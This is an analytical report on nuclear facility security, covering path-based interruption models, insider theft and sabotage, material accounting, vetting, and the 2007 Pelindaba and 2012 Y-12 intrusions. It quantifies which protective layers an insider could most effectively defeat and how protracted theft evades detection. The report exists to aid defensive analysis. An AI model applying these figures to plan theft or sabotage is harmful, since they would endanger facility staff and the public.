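In force-on-force exercises, real guards face mock attackers. The guards have to hear the alarm, understand it, collect their weapons and get into position, so the exercise tests response time as well as the fight. US nuclear facilities combine these exercises with computer simulations to estimate the probability of neutralization, but a few exercises cannot give a precise figure. For example, guards who would win half of their fights have a one-in-eight chance of winning three exercises in a row.

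### Objections to path models

The numbers behind a path result are often poorly supported. The detection and delay values in PANL's standard database come from laboratory and field experiments or from engineering judgement, and the program assumes that alarm links work and that staff follow procedures consistently. Tsvetkov suggests taking task times from repeated drills if a site has enough of them, and otherwise from experts who know both the facility and statistics, though few people are likely to be good at both.

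Sandia National Laboratories says the results mainly rank paths, and should serve as a measure of effectiveness only after field tests and an estimate of neutralization. It also has analysts vary the inputs and treat very high scores on every path as a sign of unrealistic values. Ranking holds up well against small errors that affect all paths alike, but an error in a single input can change the order. If forcing the invented site's front door takes 2.5 minutes instead of 1, an alarm there leaves enough time for an eight-minute response. The front route's score rises from 0.50 to 0.80, and the rear route becomes the weakest. These changes are abrupt because the calculation uses fixed times. In one of Sandia's examples, the probability of interruption is 0.6 for a six-minute response and zero for a seven-minute one. Varying the response time shows whether a result is close to such a drop.

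Other critics think that path models make sites look weaker than they are. In *Risk-informed Physical Security Assessment for Nuclear Power Plants* (2022), Yadav, Christian and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory argue that cautious values for each barrier can add up to an overly conservative design. The cost matters to plant owners, since security forces make up nearly 20 percent of the workforce at several nuclear plants. They also list statistical independence among the conservative assumptions. That is doubtful, because if alarms can fail together, a calculation that treats them as independent makes the site look stronger than it is. Their formula for interruption also counts every detection on the path, including those after the critical detection point. On the invented front route, it would give 0.94 for an eight-minute response, instead of 0.50.

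Their stronger objection is that path models count a sabotage attack as successful once the adversary finishes the task, even though a reactor core may take time to overheat and operators may still save it. To include that time, Yadav and colleagues linked a simulated battle at a hypothetical reactor to a timeline of the operators' response. The battle simulation records which equipment the attackers destroyed and when. A second program draws random durations for the operators' steps, such as assessing the damage, connecting portable pumps and starting a portable generator. A model of the reactor's heat and water flow calculates whether the core is damaged before the operators finish.

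In a comparison of four attack scenarios beyond the design basis threat, portable equipment reduced the probability of core damage from 0.33 to 0.04 in one scenario, but only from 0.18 to 0.13 in another. The equipment also changed which scenario was worst, so a plant that planned its guard posts using the ranking without the equipment would be preparing for the wrong scenario.

This is a more realistic measure of sabotage than the moment the last pump fails, and it gives probabilities and times, whereas a force-on-force exercise gives a win or a loss. But the operators can start only once the attackers are gone, and the study assumed that the portable equipment was already in place. Durations from plant procedures or reference studies may also underestimate how long staff need after an armed attack. A plant that removes guard posts because of such a result is relying on all of these conditions.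 The approach does not help against theft, because operators have no comparable way to undo the loss.

All of these results depend on the assumed adversary. If a better-equipped team needed only three minutes at the invented vault instead of six, the front route's probability of interruption with an eight-minute response would fall from 0.50 to zero. Analysts can repeat the calculation for stronger adversaries, as Yadav and colleagues did, to find where protection begins to fail, but they can't use it to estimate how likely such an adversary is to attack. The usual risk equation multiplies the likelihood of an attack by the chance that protection fails and by the consequences. These factors are hard to separate for a deliberate attack, because an adversary who learns that a site is weak may be more likely to attack it.

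## Why does timely detection fail against an insider acting alone?

Every path calculated so far began outside the fence, where anyone climbing in is plainly an intruder. An employee enters through the gate with a valid badge. Designers place sensors and barriers to stop people who have no right to be there, so an employee may reach the target without setting off an alarm, in which case the guards would not know to respond.

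### Access, authority and knowledge

The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (NSS 8-G, Rev. 1, January 2020) lists the attributes that give insiders an advantage over outsiders. Access lets them into rooms, equipment and computer systems, sometimes remotely. Authority lets them give orders to other staff. Knowledge helps them find their way around the facility and get past its protection. One of these attributes can be enough. For example, a manager at headquarters with little access to the plant could still issue a false delivery order.

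The guidance counts contractors, vendors, emergency crews and the regulator's inspectors as insiders, along with the operator's employees. Guards are a particular problem because they have weapons and know the defences. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry.

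The IAEA also sorts insiders by what they are willing to do. A passive insider only gives information to another adversary. An active insider takes part, for example by stealing material, ignoring an alarm or opening a door for armed intruders. A violent active insider would use force against other staff, while a non-violent one relies on stealth and deceit. The IAEA uses the term "unwitting insider" for someone who helps an adversary without knowing it, for instance by opening a malicious link in an email.

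Whether an insider is violent determines what counts as stopping the attack. The IAEA expects a non-violent insider to risk an alarm but not exposure, and to give up if challenged. It therefore considers a non-violent insider neutralized once the operator has identified them. For a violent insider, neutralization still means that the response force ends the attack.

An insider can be hard to identify. In 2014, someone inside Belgium's Doel 4 nuclear power plant opened a locked valve and drained the lubricant from the turbine, which overheated. The sabotage could not have released radioactivity, but the plant stood idle for months, and Bunn (2017), in *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials*, puts the economic damage at hundreds of millions of dollars. Two years after the sabotage, nobody knew who had done it.

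### Why the race breaks down

At the first invented site, a technician who works in the vault walks through the gate and the portal and opens the vault with a key. No sensor on the way raises an alarm that an operator would treat as an intrusion. In EASI's formula, the probability of an alarm is then zero at every layer, so the probability of interruption is also zero, even if the guards are a few steps away.

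The race between guards and adversary can still describe part of an insider's attack. If a colleague sees the technician reach for the material and calls the guards at once, the guards need six minutes to arrive and the technician needs seven to get off the site. The IAEA recommends the same response to a violent insider as to an outside attacker, but for insiders in general it says only that a path or timeline "may or may not be relevant".

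Timely detection fails mainly because insiders can choose when to act. An intruder who has climbed the fence has to keep going or flee, but an insider can take one step, then wait for weeks to see whether anyone noticed before taking the next.

*Insider Threats* (Hobbs and Moran, 2015), a set of case studies from King's College London, describes such an attack at the Koeberg nuclear power plant in South Africa. Rodney Wilkinson, a contractor and anti-apartheid activist, stole plans of the plant while working there and later returned for a second job. Directed by the African National Congress, he brought in four explosive charges one at a time, and in December 1982 he set them to go off a day later. The plant had not yet loaded its fuel, and the damage delayed its start by 18 months. Wilkinson never had to be faster than the guards. A guard had reportedly caught him bringing in forbidden goods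 before the attack but let him go with a warning.

### Scoring a sequence of actions

For insiders, analysts can replace the path with an action sequence, a list of everything the insider must do to succeed. The IAEA advises pairing each target with a defined insider and noting where each action happens and which protective measures could reveal it. The choice of insider affects the estimates, because opening a container of uranium is routine for a technician but would look odd for an accountant.

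The analyst gives each action a probability of detection, p, and combines them into the chance that at least one action gives the insider away:

cumulative detection = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

EASI also multiplies the chances of missing an adversary, then checks whether the guards can arrive within the remaining task time. For an insider, the analyst instead asks whether the operator could investigate an alarm and identify the person before the sequence is complete. That may take days or weeks.

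The probability of detecting any single action by an insider can be very low. In *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, Camp and Williams reviewed seven nuclear cases for Sandia National Laboratories and found that most of the insiders had used the access their jobs gave them. They conclude that tracking unusual behaviour is probably not enough to find people whose thefts look like ordinary work.

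### Abrupt and protracted theft

An insider can take all the material at once, which is called abrupt theft, or in small amounts over many events, which is called protracted theft. For example, a technician at a fuel plant who wants five kilograms of uranium powder could take one full container, or 100 grams on each of fifty working days.

| Step | Chance of detection, abrupt theft | Chance of detection, one small removal |
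|---|---|---|
| Entering the storage room | 0.10 (outside the schedule) | 0 (part of the day's work) |
| Taking the powder | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Carrying it out of the plant | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| All three steps | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| The whole theft | 0.69 | 0.64 |

The last figure for the protracted theft is the chance of at least one detection in fifty removals, each with a 2 percent chance of being detected: 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64. The two thefts are therefore about equally likely to be detected. If the abrupt theft is detected, the technician is still on the site with all the material, whereas detection of the protracted theft comes on average at about the 21st removal, after two kilograms have left the plant.

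Detection prevents the theft only if it comes before the technician has taken the full quantity. If the technician needs just one kilogram, there are only ten removals to detect, and the chance of detecting at least one is 18 percent. If an investigation takes ten working days and the technician keeps stealing meanwhile, an alarm during the last ten of the fifty removals comes too late, and the chance of timely detection falls from 64 to 55 percent. The 40th removal then serves as the critical detection point.

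| Removals needed | Cumulative detection at 0.5% each | At 2% each | At 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| 25 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.87 | more than 0.99 |

The IAEA advises evaluators to consider that repeating an action raises the chance of detection. But detection may not be independent from one removal to the next, just as it may not be between EASI's sensors, because a thief who succeeds once may have found a permanent gap. Suppose the analyst thinks it equally likely that the plant's checks detect 4 percent of such removals or none at all. The average is still 2 percent, but the chance of detecting at least one of fifty removals is 0.44, instead of the 0.64 it would be if they were independent.

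The insider could also hide the material inside the plant and take it all out at once. With the table's figures, there would then be fifty chances of detection of 0.01 each inside the plant and one of 0.50 at the exit, which combine to 0.70. Until the material leaves the plant, the operator can still recover all of it. The IAEA therefore has analysts examine this scenario separately from one in which the material leaves the site each time.

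An abrupt theft took place at a General Electric fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, in January 1979. According to Hobbs and Moran, David Learned Dale, a temporary worker, entered on a Friday night and left about an hour later with two cans of low-enriched uranium. He had no permission to be there at that hour, but management learned of the theft only on Monday, when the plant manager found Dale's letter demanding $100,000.

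In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch research institute in Russia, stole about 1.5 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium in 25 to 30 removals over three and a half months. Police then arrested him by chance, along with neighbours they suspected of stealing batteries. He had originally wanted 1.2 kilograms, which he would have reached after 20 to 24 removals of the same size. A 2 percent chance of detection each time would have given the institute roughly one chance in three of catching him before he had that much. But Luch apparently had no two-person rule in his laboratory and no radiation monitors at its exits, so the actual chance of detecting this protracted theft was probably close to zero, however many removals he made.

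### What material accounting can reveal

Even when nobody sees a removal, the missing material may show up in the records. Material accounting compares the book inventory, the amount that should be present according to measured receipts and shipments, with the physical inventory, the amount staff find when they measure it. The difference is called material unaccounted for. Kikuchi (2017), in *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material*, argues that plants need such measurements because criminals could coerce any worker, even one who has passed every check.

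Nuclear material accounting has to cover more for security than for international safeguards, which are meant to show that states are not diverting material to weapons. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, gives the example of workers leaving bomb material on a table overnight, which matters little for safeguards but could matter a great deal for security.

Even without a theft, the two inventories rarely match exactly, because some material collects in pipes and ducts and every measurement has an error. Plants therefore treat losses below a set limit as normal. At Luch, the limit was about 3 percent. Camp calculates in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider* that Smirnov took 1 percent of the facility's material in total, while Hobbs and Moran report that he could take 1 percent a month. On either account, he could have taken about three times as much and stayed within the limit.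 Smirnov's job also included weighing and accounting for the uranium, so the institute was relying on records he kept himself.

A hypothetical process area shows how measurement error limits accounting. Suppose the difference between the inventories has a standard deviation of one kilogram, and staff investigate any shortfall above two kilograms. About 2 percent of inventories then produce a false alarm. A worker steals 1.5 kilograms in equal parts over three inventory periods, so each inventory has a 7 percent chance of showing a shortfall above the limit. Only the first two inventories can reveal the theft in time, because the third comes after all the material has gone. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them reveals the theft is 13 percent.

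Better measurements would make timely detection much more likely. If the standard deviation were 0.25 kilograms and the limit 0.5, each inventory would have an even chance of revealing the loss, and the chance of timely detection would be 0.75. If the worker took all 1.5 kilograms at once and left the site, the next inventory would almost certainly reveal the loss, but too late to stop the theft.

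The interval between inventories matters as well. If a plant takes inventory once a year and a theft as long as Smirnov's begins on a random date, the chance of an inventory during the theft is only 29 percent. In a passage Kikuchi quotes, the IAEA's *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes* (2015) acknowledges that physical inventories may not always ensure timely detection.

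Kikuchi proposes near-real-time accounting, in which a plant takes frequent inventories, uses instruments inside the process, and estimates whatever it cannot measure. Several Japanese plutonium plants already do this for international safeguards. He also proposes dividing plants into smaller accounting areas, which should reduce the error in each. To show that accounting can detect losses, he cites THORP, a British reprocessing plant, where comparing shipments with receipts revealed a leak of plutonium solution. However, the leak took long monitoring to find, even though nobody was falsifying records to hide it.

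### Locks, colleagues and exit searches

Other measures may catch the insider in the act. Containment keeps the material in locked storage, with seals that show when someone has opened a container. The IAEA recommends taking out only the minimum needed for the work. Locks and restraints near the material help when someone is watching the area, because they slow the theft and give others more time to notice it. They are only a small obstacle to an insider who has enough time and is not being watched.

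Under the two-person rule, nobody works alone with the material. The two people must be able to see each other and the material, and both must know the work well enough to recognize an unauthorized action. If the rule raised the chance of detection at the invented fuel plant from 2 to 10 percent per removal, the chance of catching the technician within the first ten removals would rise from 18 to 65 percent.

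The two-person rule works less well when long-standing colleagues stop watching each other, so the IAEA recommends rotating the pairs. It fails if both people are conspiring. Bunn reports that many countries, including the United States, mainly design their protection against a single insider. In a survey he cites, most nuclear security experts did not consider a conspiracy credible in their own country. Yet a study of major thefts outside the nuclear industry found that cases with several insiders were somewhat more common than cases with one.

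Exit searches are especially useful against protracted theft, because the thief has to carry material out many times. If guards search one departing worker in ten at random and always find hidden material, they have a 10 percent chance of stopping an abrupt theft but a 93 percent chance of catching someone who needs 25 removals. The IAEA recommends radiation and metal detectors at exits, and checks on people leaving during emergencies and drills.

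An exit monitor stopped a theft at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States in 2009. Alex Maestas, a technician, was leaving a plutonium building with a piece of gold worth about $2,000 when the monitor detected plutonium contamination on the gold. Camp and Williams call this a rare success for protective measures.

### How often are insiders involved?

Hobbs and Moran report that every theft of highly enriched uranium or plutonium known from open sources involved insiders. Bunn says that insiders carried out or assisted nearly all nuclear thefts and sabotage whose circumstances are known. *Insider Threat to Nuclear and Radiological Materials* (2012), a US government fact sheet, also attributes almost all known thefts of nuclear material to insiders. These statements probably rest on much the same small set of cases, so their agreement is little extra evidence of how often insiders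 are involved.

Bunn also notes that in every known theft of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the response force did not act before the theft was complete. This is what one would expect if timely detection fails against insiders, but it is partly true by definition, because a theft that guards stopped would count as an attempt. Some attempts do fail. For example, Russia's security service announced in 1998 that it had foiled a plot by several insiders to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a facility in the Chelyabinsk region.

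Camp and Williams describe their seven cases as the most thorough public account, but only Smirnov's was a theft of weapon-grade material in quantity. The others were Dale's theft of low-enriched uranium, the Maestas case, two Russian cases involving other isotopes, and sabotage at Koeberg and at Doel. Three of the seven followed pay cuts after the Soviet collapse, so they are weak evidence about well-paid staff elsewhere.

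The facility's own protection stopped the insider in time in only one of the seven cases, that of Maestas. Even if the seven were a random sample, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true share of insiders stopped this way would run from below 1 percent to about 58 percent. But the sample is biased, because it omits undiscovered thefts and facilities have reasons to keep failed attempts quiet. Smirnov was caught by luck, so other drawn-out thefts may well have gone unnoticed.

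The cases therefore support the claim that insiders can steal nuclear material without triggering a guard response. They cannot show how many insiders try or what share of attempts succeed.

### Vetting and its record

If detection is this uncertain, it makes sense to keep likely thieves away from the material. The IAEA recommends that operators verify applicants' identity and work history and assess their trustworthiness, looking for debts, addiction, grievances or extreme beliefs. Reliability programs continue these checks after hiring, with repeated assessments, drug and alcohol tests, and managers trained to notice worrying behaviour. Operators can also help employees in difficulty and suspend the access of anyone whose situation has changed.

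If vetting halved the number of insiders who attempt a protracted theft at the hypothetical fuel plant, it would prevent as many successful thefts as raising the cumulative probability of detection from 64 to 82 percent. But nobody can measure such a reduction, and the IAEA acknowledges that preventive measures are difficult to evaluate quantitatively. It recommends testing whether the procedures are adequate and whether staff follow them.

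The public record on vetting consists mostly of failures. Smirnov had worked at Luch for about 25 years and had his employer's trust. Bunn and Sagan (2018), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*, note that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie-detector tests. They also describe Ilyass Boughalab, who passed a security review in 2009 for access to vital areas at Doel 4 and left to fight for terrorists in Syria in late 2012. He had nothing to do with the sabotage at Doel 4. His family said he became radicalized after the review, and if so, the review could not have detected it. These cases cannot give a failure rate because they leave out the people whom vetting turned away before they could steal.

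Vetting also cannot protect against coercion. In 2004, thieves in Northern Ireland took the families of two bank managers hostage and forced the managers to help steal £26 million. The bank had a two-person rule for opening the vault, but the thieves defeated it by coercing both managers.

Warning signs are easier to recognize after an insider has acted. Bunn cites research on insider cyber cases in which 97 percent of perpetrators had previously come to the attention of colleagues or supervisors for worrying behaviour. That is a good argument for reporting, but the figure doesn't show how many innocent employees behave the same way. If 5 percent of honest staff do, a plant with 2,000 workers and one future thief would have about 100 people to investigate, at most one of whom would be the thief. Treating them all as suspects would soon discourage reporting, which is one reason Bunn wants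 programs that offer troubled employees help.

Reporting an insider does not help if nobody acts on the report. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s, was reported three times by a colleague for keeping restricted information at home. According to Hobbs and Moran, his employer opened no official investigation.

Operators can also reduce the opportunity to steal without judging anyone's character. Bunn reports that nearly all known thefts of plutonium and highly enriched uranium involved material in bulk forms such as powder, which is easier to remove unnoticed than finished fuel assemblies too heavy to carry. He recommends keeping material in fewer places, processing less of it in bulk, and mixing plutonium with uranium so that a thief has to take several times as much. If mixing multiplied the amount by five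 at the invented fuel plant, the technician would need 250 removals instead of fifty. With a 2 percent chance of detection each time, the chance of detecting at least one removal would rise from 64 to more than 99 percent.

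## How does an insider's help change an armed attack's timeline?

An armed team from outside has to finish before the guards stop it, while a lone insider may never face that time limit. Analysts can therefore still use EASI when an insider helps an armed team, but they change its inputs. An insider who switches off a sensor lowers a detection probability, one who unlocks a door shortens a task, and one who sends the guards to the wrong gate lengthens the response time. An insider who only passes on information changes which path the team takes, and when.

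### What information is worth

Path searches already assume that the adversary knows the site's protection, so an informant who supplies this knowledge doesn't change the calculated result.

Setiawan (2020), in *Analisis Ancaman Orang Dalam dan Strategi Intrusi Sistem Proteksi Fisik Reaktor Nuklir*, estimated the chance of interrupting attackers at a hypothetical version of an experimental reactor planned at Serpong, Indonesia. The chance was 0.91 for attackers who sneaked all the way, 0.89 for those who hurried all the way, and 0.86 for those who sneaked as far as the critical detection point and then hurried, which requires knowing where that point is. The detection and delay values used in all three estimates assume that the attackers have already learned the site's layout and protection from an insider.

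An insider's advice on when to attack may help attackers more than advice on where. The IAEA notes that insiders can choose the best time for a malicious act, such as a night when a sensor is out for repair. A path search that uses the sensor's normal detection probability would not account for the outage.

### One insider, three layers

In the three-layer example, guards who take 15 minutes to respond interrupt 66% of attacks. The table shows what happens if an insider removes detection, delay or both at one layer. These figures are new calculations from Gordon and Wyss's inputs, not results they published.

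| Layer where the insider helps | Detection lost | Delay lost | Both lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Portal | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Vault | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

An insider who can switch off only the vault sensor doesn't help the attackers, because that sensor's alarms come too late for guards to act on. Switching off the portal sensor would help them far more, since it raises most of the alarms that guards can act on.

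Opening the portal door helps the attackers even more than disabling its sensor. It cuts the attack from 30 minutes to 10, so after an alarm at the fence the guards have 10 minutes to respond instead of 30, and they need 15. The loss of a barrier makes every earlier alarm less useful, while the loss of a sensor removes only that sensor's alarms.

Partial help also works differently for sensors and barriers. The probability of interruption is linear in each detection probability, so halving the portal sensor's detection probability lowers it half as much as switching the sensor off. NSSPI, the nuclear security institute at Texas A&M University, reports that Setiawan's 2018 thesis there found a non-linear relationship for delay. In the three-layer example, halving the delay at the portal lowers the probability of interruption from 0.66 to 0.45, and removing the remaining ten minutes lowers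 it to 0.11. A guard who hurries visitors through a check may therefore reduce it less than half as much as one who leaves the door open.

Some posts affect all three layers. If a dispatcher delays the response by ten minutes, the probability of interruption falls to 0.33, assuming the standard deviation of the response time stays at 30 percent of its mean. It falls to 0.30 if the dispatcher adds exactly ten minutes every time. An alarm station operator who dismisses half the alarms at random lowers it to 0.37, and one who dismisses them all lowers it to zero.

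### Two open locks at a research reactor

Hawila and Chirayath (2016), in *Nuclear Security Risk Analysis*, applied this approach to a hypothetical five-megawatt research reactor that uses highly enriched uranium. They used an adversary sequence diagram to select a vulnerable path on which saboteurs avoid the guarded main entrance, pass several barriers and destroy a pump. The guards need 75 seconds to respond. Without inside help, the probability that they interrupt the saboteurs on this path is 0.97.

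To model collusion, they assumed that an insider had deactivated two locks, so they set the delay at those barriers to zero. With every detection probability unchanged, the probability of interruption fell to 0.68.

With the locks open, the published task times add up to an average of 99 seconds for the whole attack. The sensors at the two unlocked barriers still have detection probabilities of 0.80 and 0.96, but they now react with only about 72 and 69 seconds left. This puts both sensors past the critical detection point, even though the insider did not tamper with them. The site would still detect almost every attack, but it would depend mainly on the fence sensor for a timely alarm.

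EASI reproduces the 0.68 if each sensor reacts in the middle of its task and the response time has a standard deviation of 30 percent. With the same inputs but a 60-second response, it gives 0.87, so guards who responded 15 seconds faster would not fully make up for the two locks. Hawila and Chirayath's fixed-time formula would give 0.80 for the collusion case.

The fall from 0.97 to 0.68 means that the guards fail to interrupt 32 percent of attacks instead of 3 percent. NSSPI's *Nuclear Security Risk Evaluation Using Adversary Pathway Analysis Methodology*, the summary of the project behind the study, uses the usual risk equation. In that equation, the insider multiplies the risk by more than ten if the guards win every fight they reach in time and an attack with an insider is as likely as one without. The second assumption is doubtful because the attackers first have to find a willing insider.

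The study also kept the attackers on the same path after the locks were open. An insider with keys to other doors might make a different path even weaker. To find the site's lowest score, an analyst would have to change the inputs for each plausible insider and search all the paths again.

### Choosing the insider

NSSPI reports that in the 2018 thesis's simulations of a hypothetical facility, which included collusion, interruption values were lowest when an insider interfered with the protection. Among the outsiders' strategies, hurrying all the way produced the lowest value, although analysts usually assume in path searches that an adversary does best by sneaking first. NSSPI attributes this result to the facility's unbalanced protection and warns that analysis based on the critical detection point may not suit every site. An insider can unbalance a balanced site, so the attackers' best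 tactics may change along with their best path.

Setiawan's 2020 study gave each of the three strategies one insider, who removed detection, delay or both at one point on the path. The guards took an average of 510 seconds to respond. Each result is the mean of 10,000 simulations.

| Insider's help | Sneaking | Hurrying | Sneaking, then hurrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Detection removed | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
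| Delay removed | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Both removed | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

In the sneaking column, an insider who removes both detection and delay seems to do less harm than one who removes only detection, because the two insiders work at different places. The one who removes only detection disables a sensor that would otherwise detect 80 percent of intruders. The one who removes both does so at an outer vehicle gate, where the sensor is poor and the delay comes early.

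For the team that sneaks and then hurries, the most useful barrier to remove is an inner door that takes 180 seconds to get through. The guards need 510 seconds to respond. An alarm at that door normally gives them 640, but only 460 if the door's delay is removed. The same effect occurs at Hawila and Chirayath's reactor. Setiawan describes the site in the abstract as especially vulnerable to interference with detection, but emphasizes delay in the conclusion. The table supports the abstract for sneaking attackers and the conclusion for the other two strategies.

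Andiwijayakusuma, Asmoro and colleagues (2024), in *Insider Intervention Model in the Sabotage Attack Scenario*, instead ran 100,000 simulations of another hypothetical reactor site, placing the insider at a random layer each time. The mean probability of interruption fell from 0.81 to 0.78 when the insider eliminated detection and to 0.72 when the insider eliminated delay. When the insider only weakened a layer by a random amount, the mean fell to 0.79 for detection and 0.77 for delay.

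Some cases are much worse than these averages. When the insider eliminated delay, 10 percent of the simulations gave a probability below 0.6, and some gave only about 0.2. The average is relevant if attackers have to accept any employee willing to help. If they can choose whom to recruit or coerce, the layer whose loss lowers the probability most matters more. In the three-layer example, losing the delay at a random layer gives an average of 0.36, but losing it at the portal gives 0.11. *MAPPS* (Setiawan, Chirayath and Kitcher, 2019), a paper on a simulation tool that covers collusion, also warns analysts to examine the lowest results as well as the mean.

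### When the guards arrive in time but lose

The probability of interruption can stay high even when an insider's help is valuable. US analysts have had a tool for one such case since at least 1989, when *An Overview of ASSESS*, by Al-Ayat, Cousins and Matter, described software for evaluating protection against insiders, outsiders and "hand-off collusion" between them. In hand-off collusion, the insider brings the material part of the way and outsiders take it from there.

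Cipiti, Parks and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Security Model Development of an Electrochemical Facility*, simulated an insider-assisted theft at a generic plant for reprocessing spent nuclear fuel. The insider secretly collects material over time and leaves it where an armed team can reach it without breaking into the vault. The probability of interruption is 0.99 with or without the insider, because guards are already on site. But the insider's help cuts the attackers' total time from 956 to 452 seconds. The two outside police officers need ten minutes to arrive, so the ten guards on site have to fight without them.

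Against six attackers, the defenders won 75 of 100 simulated fights when the attackers had no insider and 60 when an insider helped them. Against five attackers, the insider's help reduced the defenders' wins from 93 to 87, and against four they won 93 either way. With only 100 simulations per case, small differences may be due to chance, but the loss of police support is a plausible reason for the drop against six attackers. An analyst who reported only the probability of interruption would have concluded that the insider made no difference.

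The simulations also tested two ways to make up for the lost time, neither of which requires knowing who the insider is. Adding mantraps (small entrance rooms with a door at each end) and changing the guards' response raised the guards' wins against six attackers from 60 to 92. Then moving an outdoor patrol inside, where the attackers could not ambush it first, raised them to 96. Against eight attackers, wins rose from 34 to 50 after the first step and to 79 after the second.

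### What if the insider fails or is caught?

All these models assume that the insider does exactly what was promised, but a real insider may lose their nerve, be off sick or turn the wrong switch. If the insider at the three-layer site fails to disable the portal sensor in one attack out of five, the average probability of interruption rises from 0.30 to 0.37.

The chance of being caught beforehand matters more, because it can stop the attack altogether. If c is the chance that someone exposes the plot in time, then

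chance that the attack fails = c + (1 − c) × probability of interruption with the insider's help

These figures count every interrupted attack as a failure. Without an insider, the three-layer site stops 66 percent of attacks. An insider who disables the portal sensor improves the attackers' odds only if the chance of exposure is below about 51 percent. That threshold is 61 percent for an insider who opens the portal door and 28 percent for one who disables the fence sensor. For the vault sensor it is below 1 percent, so recruiting someone to disable it would almost certainly be a mistake.

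Nobody has good data on c. Bunn points out that insiders may plan for months or years, but long preparation also gives colleagues more chances to notice something. The IAEA warns that an insider may tamper with protection equipment well before the act, which a test could detect. Suppose a colleague tests a sensor once a week at a time the insider cannot predict. If the insider disables the sensor three days before the attack, there is a 43 percent chance that a test happens before the attack, but if the insider disables it an hour before, there is almost no chance.

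In their reprocessing plant simulation, Cipiti and colleagues assumed that the insider collected the material unnoticed, though the plant's accounting and staff would have had chances to detect it. Including those chances could reverse the result. If accounting and staff together had a 37.5 percent chance of exposing the insider before the armed attack, the plant would stop six attackers with inside help as often as six without it. Durán and Wyss's *Extended Probabilistic Path Analysis to Evaluate Operational Strategies to Mitigate Insider Adversaries* develops a way to include such accounting checks in path analysis, alongside detection by the physical protection system.

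### Dividing up the access

Hawila and Chirayath recommend the two-person rule, hidden sensors, background checks, reliability programs and several other measures against collusion, but did not calculate the effect of any of them. The three-layer example gives a rough idea of the effect of measures that divide access.

Separating duties helps most at the portal. If one employee controls both the door and its sensor, that person can reduce the probability of interruption to 0.06. Giving the sensor to someone else raises this only to 0.11, which is still very poor, because the door provides most of the delay. Requiring two people to open the door keeps the probability at 0.66 unless both help the attackers.

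Attackers would then have to recruit two people. If each recruitment attempt has a 30 percent chance of exposing the plot, and the two are independent, the overall chance of exposure is 51 percent. Two close friends would be a much smaller obstacle, since the second may be no more likely than the first to report the plan.

Separation matters just as much in the alarm station, where one person could otherwise suppress every alarm. Suppose a second station receives the same alarms and its operators pass on 90 percent of them. A dishonest operator in the first station then lowers the probability of interruption from 0.66 to about 0.60, rather than to zero. The second station must be able to call the guards itself, because a dispatcher who handles calls from both stations could still delay the response.

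An insider who doesn't know about a hidden sensor cannot disable it or warn the attackers about it. If the insider disables the portal's known sensor but a hidden one beside it still detects half of all intruders, the probability of interruption is 0.55 instead of 0.30. The technicians who install and maintain the hidden sensor know about it, so they should not also be responsible for the known one.

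## What did the Pelindaba and Y-12 intrusions show about the assumptions?

Every input to a path calculation is a prediction about how equipment and people will perform during an attack. Investigators could check some of those predictions after intruders got into Pelindaba in South Africa in 2007 and Y-12 in the United States in 2012, two sites that store highly enriched uranium. The intruders did not reach the uranium at either site.

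### Pelindaba, November 2007

Pelindaba is South Africa's main nuclear research centre. Its vault holds uranium from the six nuclear bombs that the apartheid government built and later dismantled. Foreign experts estimated the amount at about 220 kilograms, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2015), a US investigative news organisation.

Shortly after midnight on 8 November 2007, four armed men cut through Pelindaba's electrified perimeter fence. One of them disabled alarms, cut a communications cable and shut off the power to part of the fence. The four walked three quarters of a mile uphill to the fire station, took a ladder from a fire engine and climbed into the emergency control centre next door.

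They may have expected little resistance there. The supervisor scheduled for that shift used a wheelchair, but he had swapped with a colleague so he could go to a party. She had brought a dog and her fiancé, Anton Gerber, an off-duty emergency officer. The dog's barking alerted Gerber, who fought the intruders until one shot him in the chest. His fiancée phoned for help, and the men fled. *Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2010) reports that they had spent 45 minutes inside the perimeter and that the site's guards never engaged them.

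A second group attacked another part of the perimeter at about the same time, and accounts conflict on whether the guards interrupted and neutralized this armed attack or failed completely. Bunn writes that the group fired on the guards, who reportedly fled. AFP's *Armed gangs target SAfrican nuclear facility* (2007) reports that a guard opened fire and the intruders fled, and Sowetan's *No threat to reactor* (2008) also reports that a patrol drove them off.

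Accounts also differ on smaller details. According to Necsa, the state corporation that runs the site, Gerber raised the alarm himself and the intruders stole a computer (World Nuclear News, *IAEA concludes lessons of Pelindaba break-in*). Zenko (2007) reported in *A Nuclear Site Is Breached* that they left the computer behind.

### Burglary or an attempt on the uranium?

Prosecutors had charged nobody by 2015, so no court had tested any account of the motive. Zenko reported that police arrested three suspects, aged 17 to 28, about a week after the raid. The Center for Public Integrity mentioned only one arrest, of a man using the SIM card from a stolen phone. Police decided he had found it outside the fence, and they deported him.

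South African officials have called the raid a routine burglary. Experts from the IAEA (2008), who visited at South Africa's invitation, reported "no evidence that sensitive nuclear areas were under any threat" at any time. The Center for Public Integrity points out that the South African government had to clear that statement before its release.

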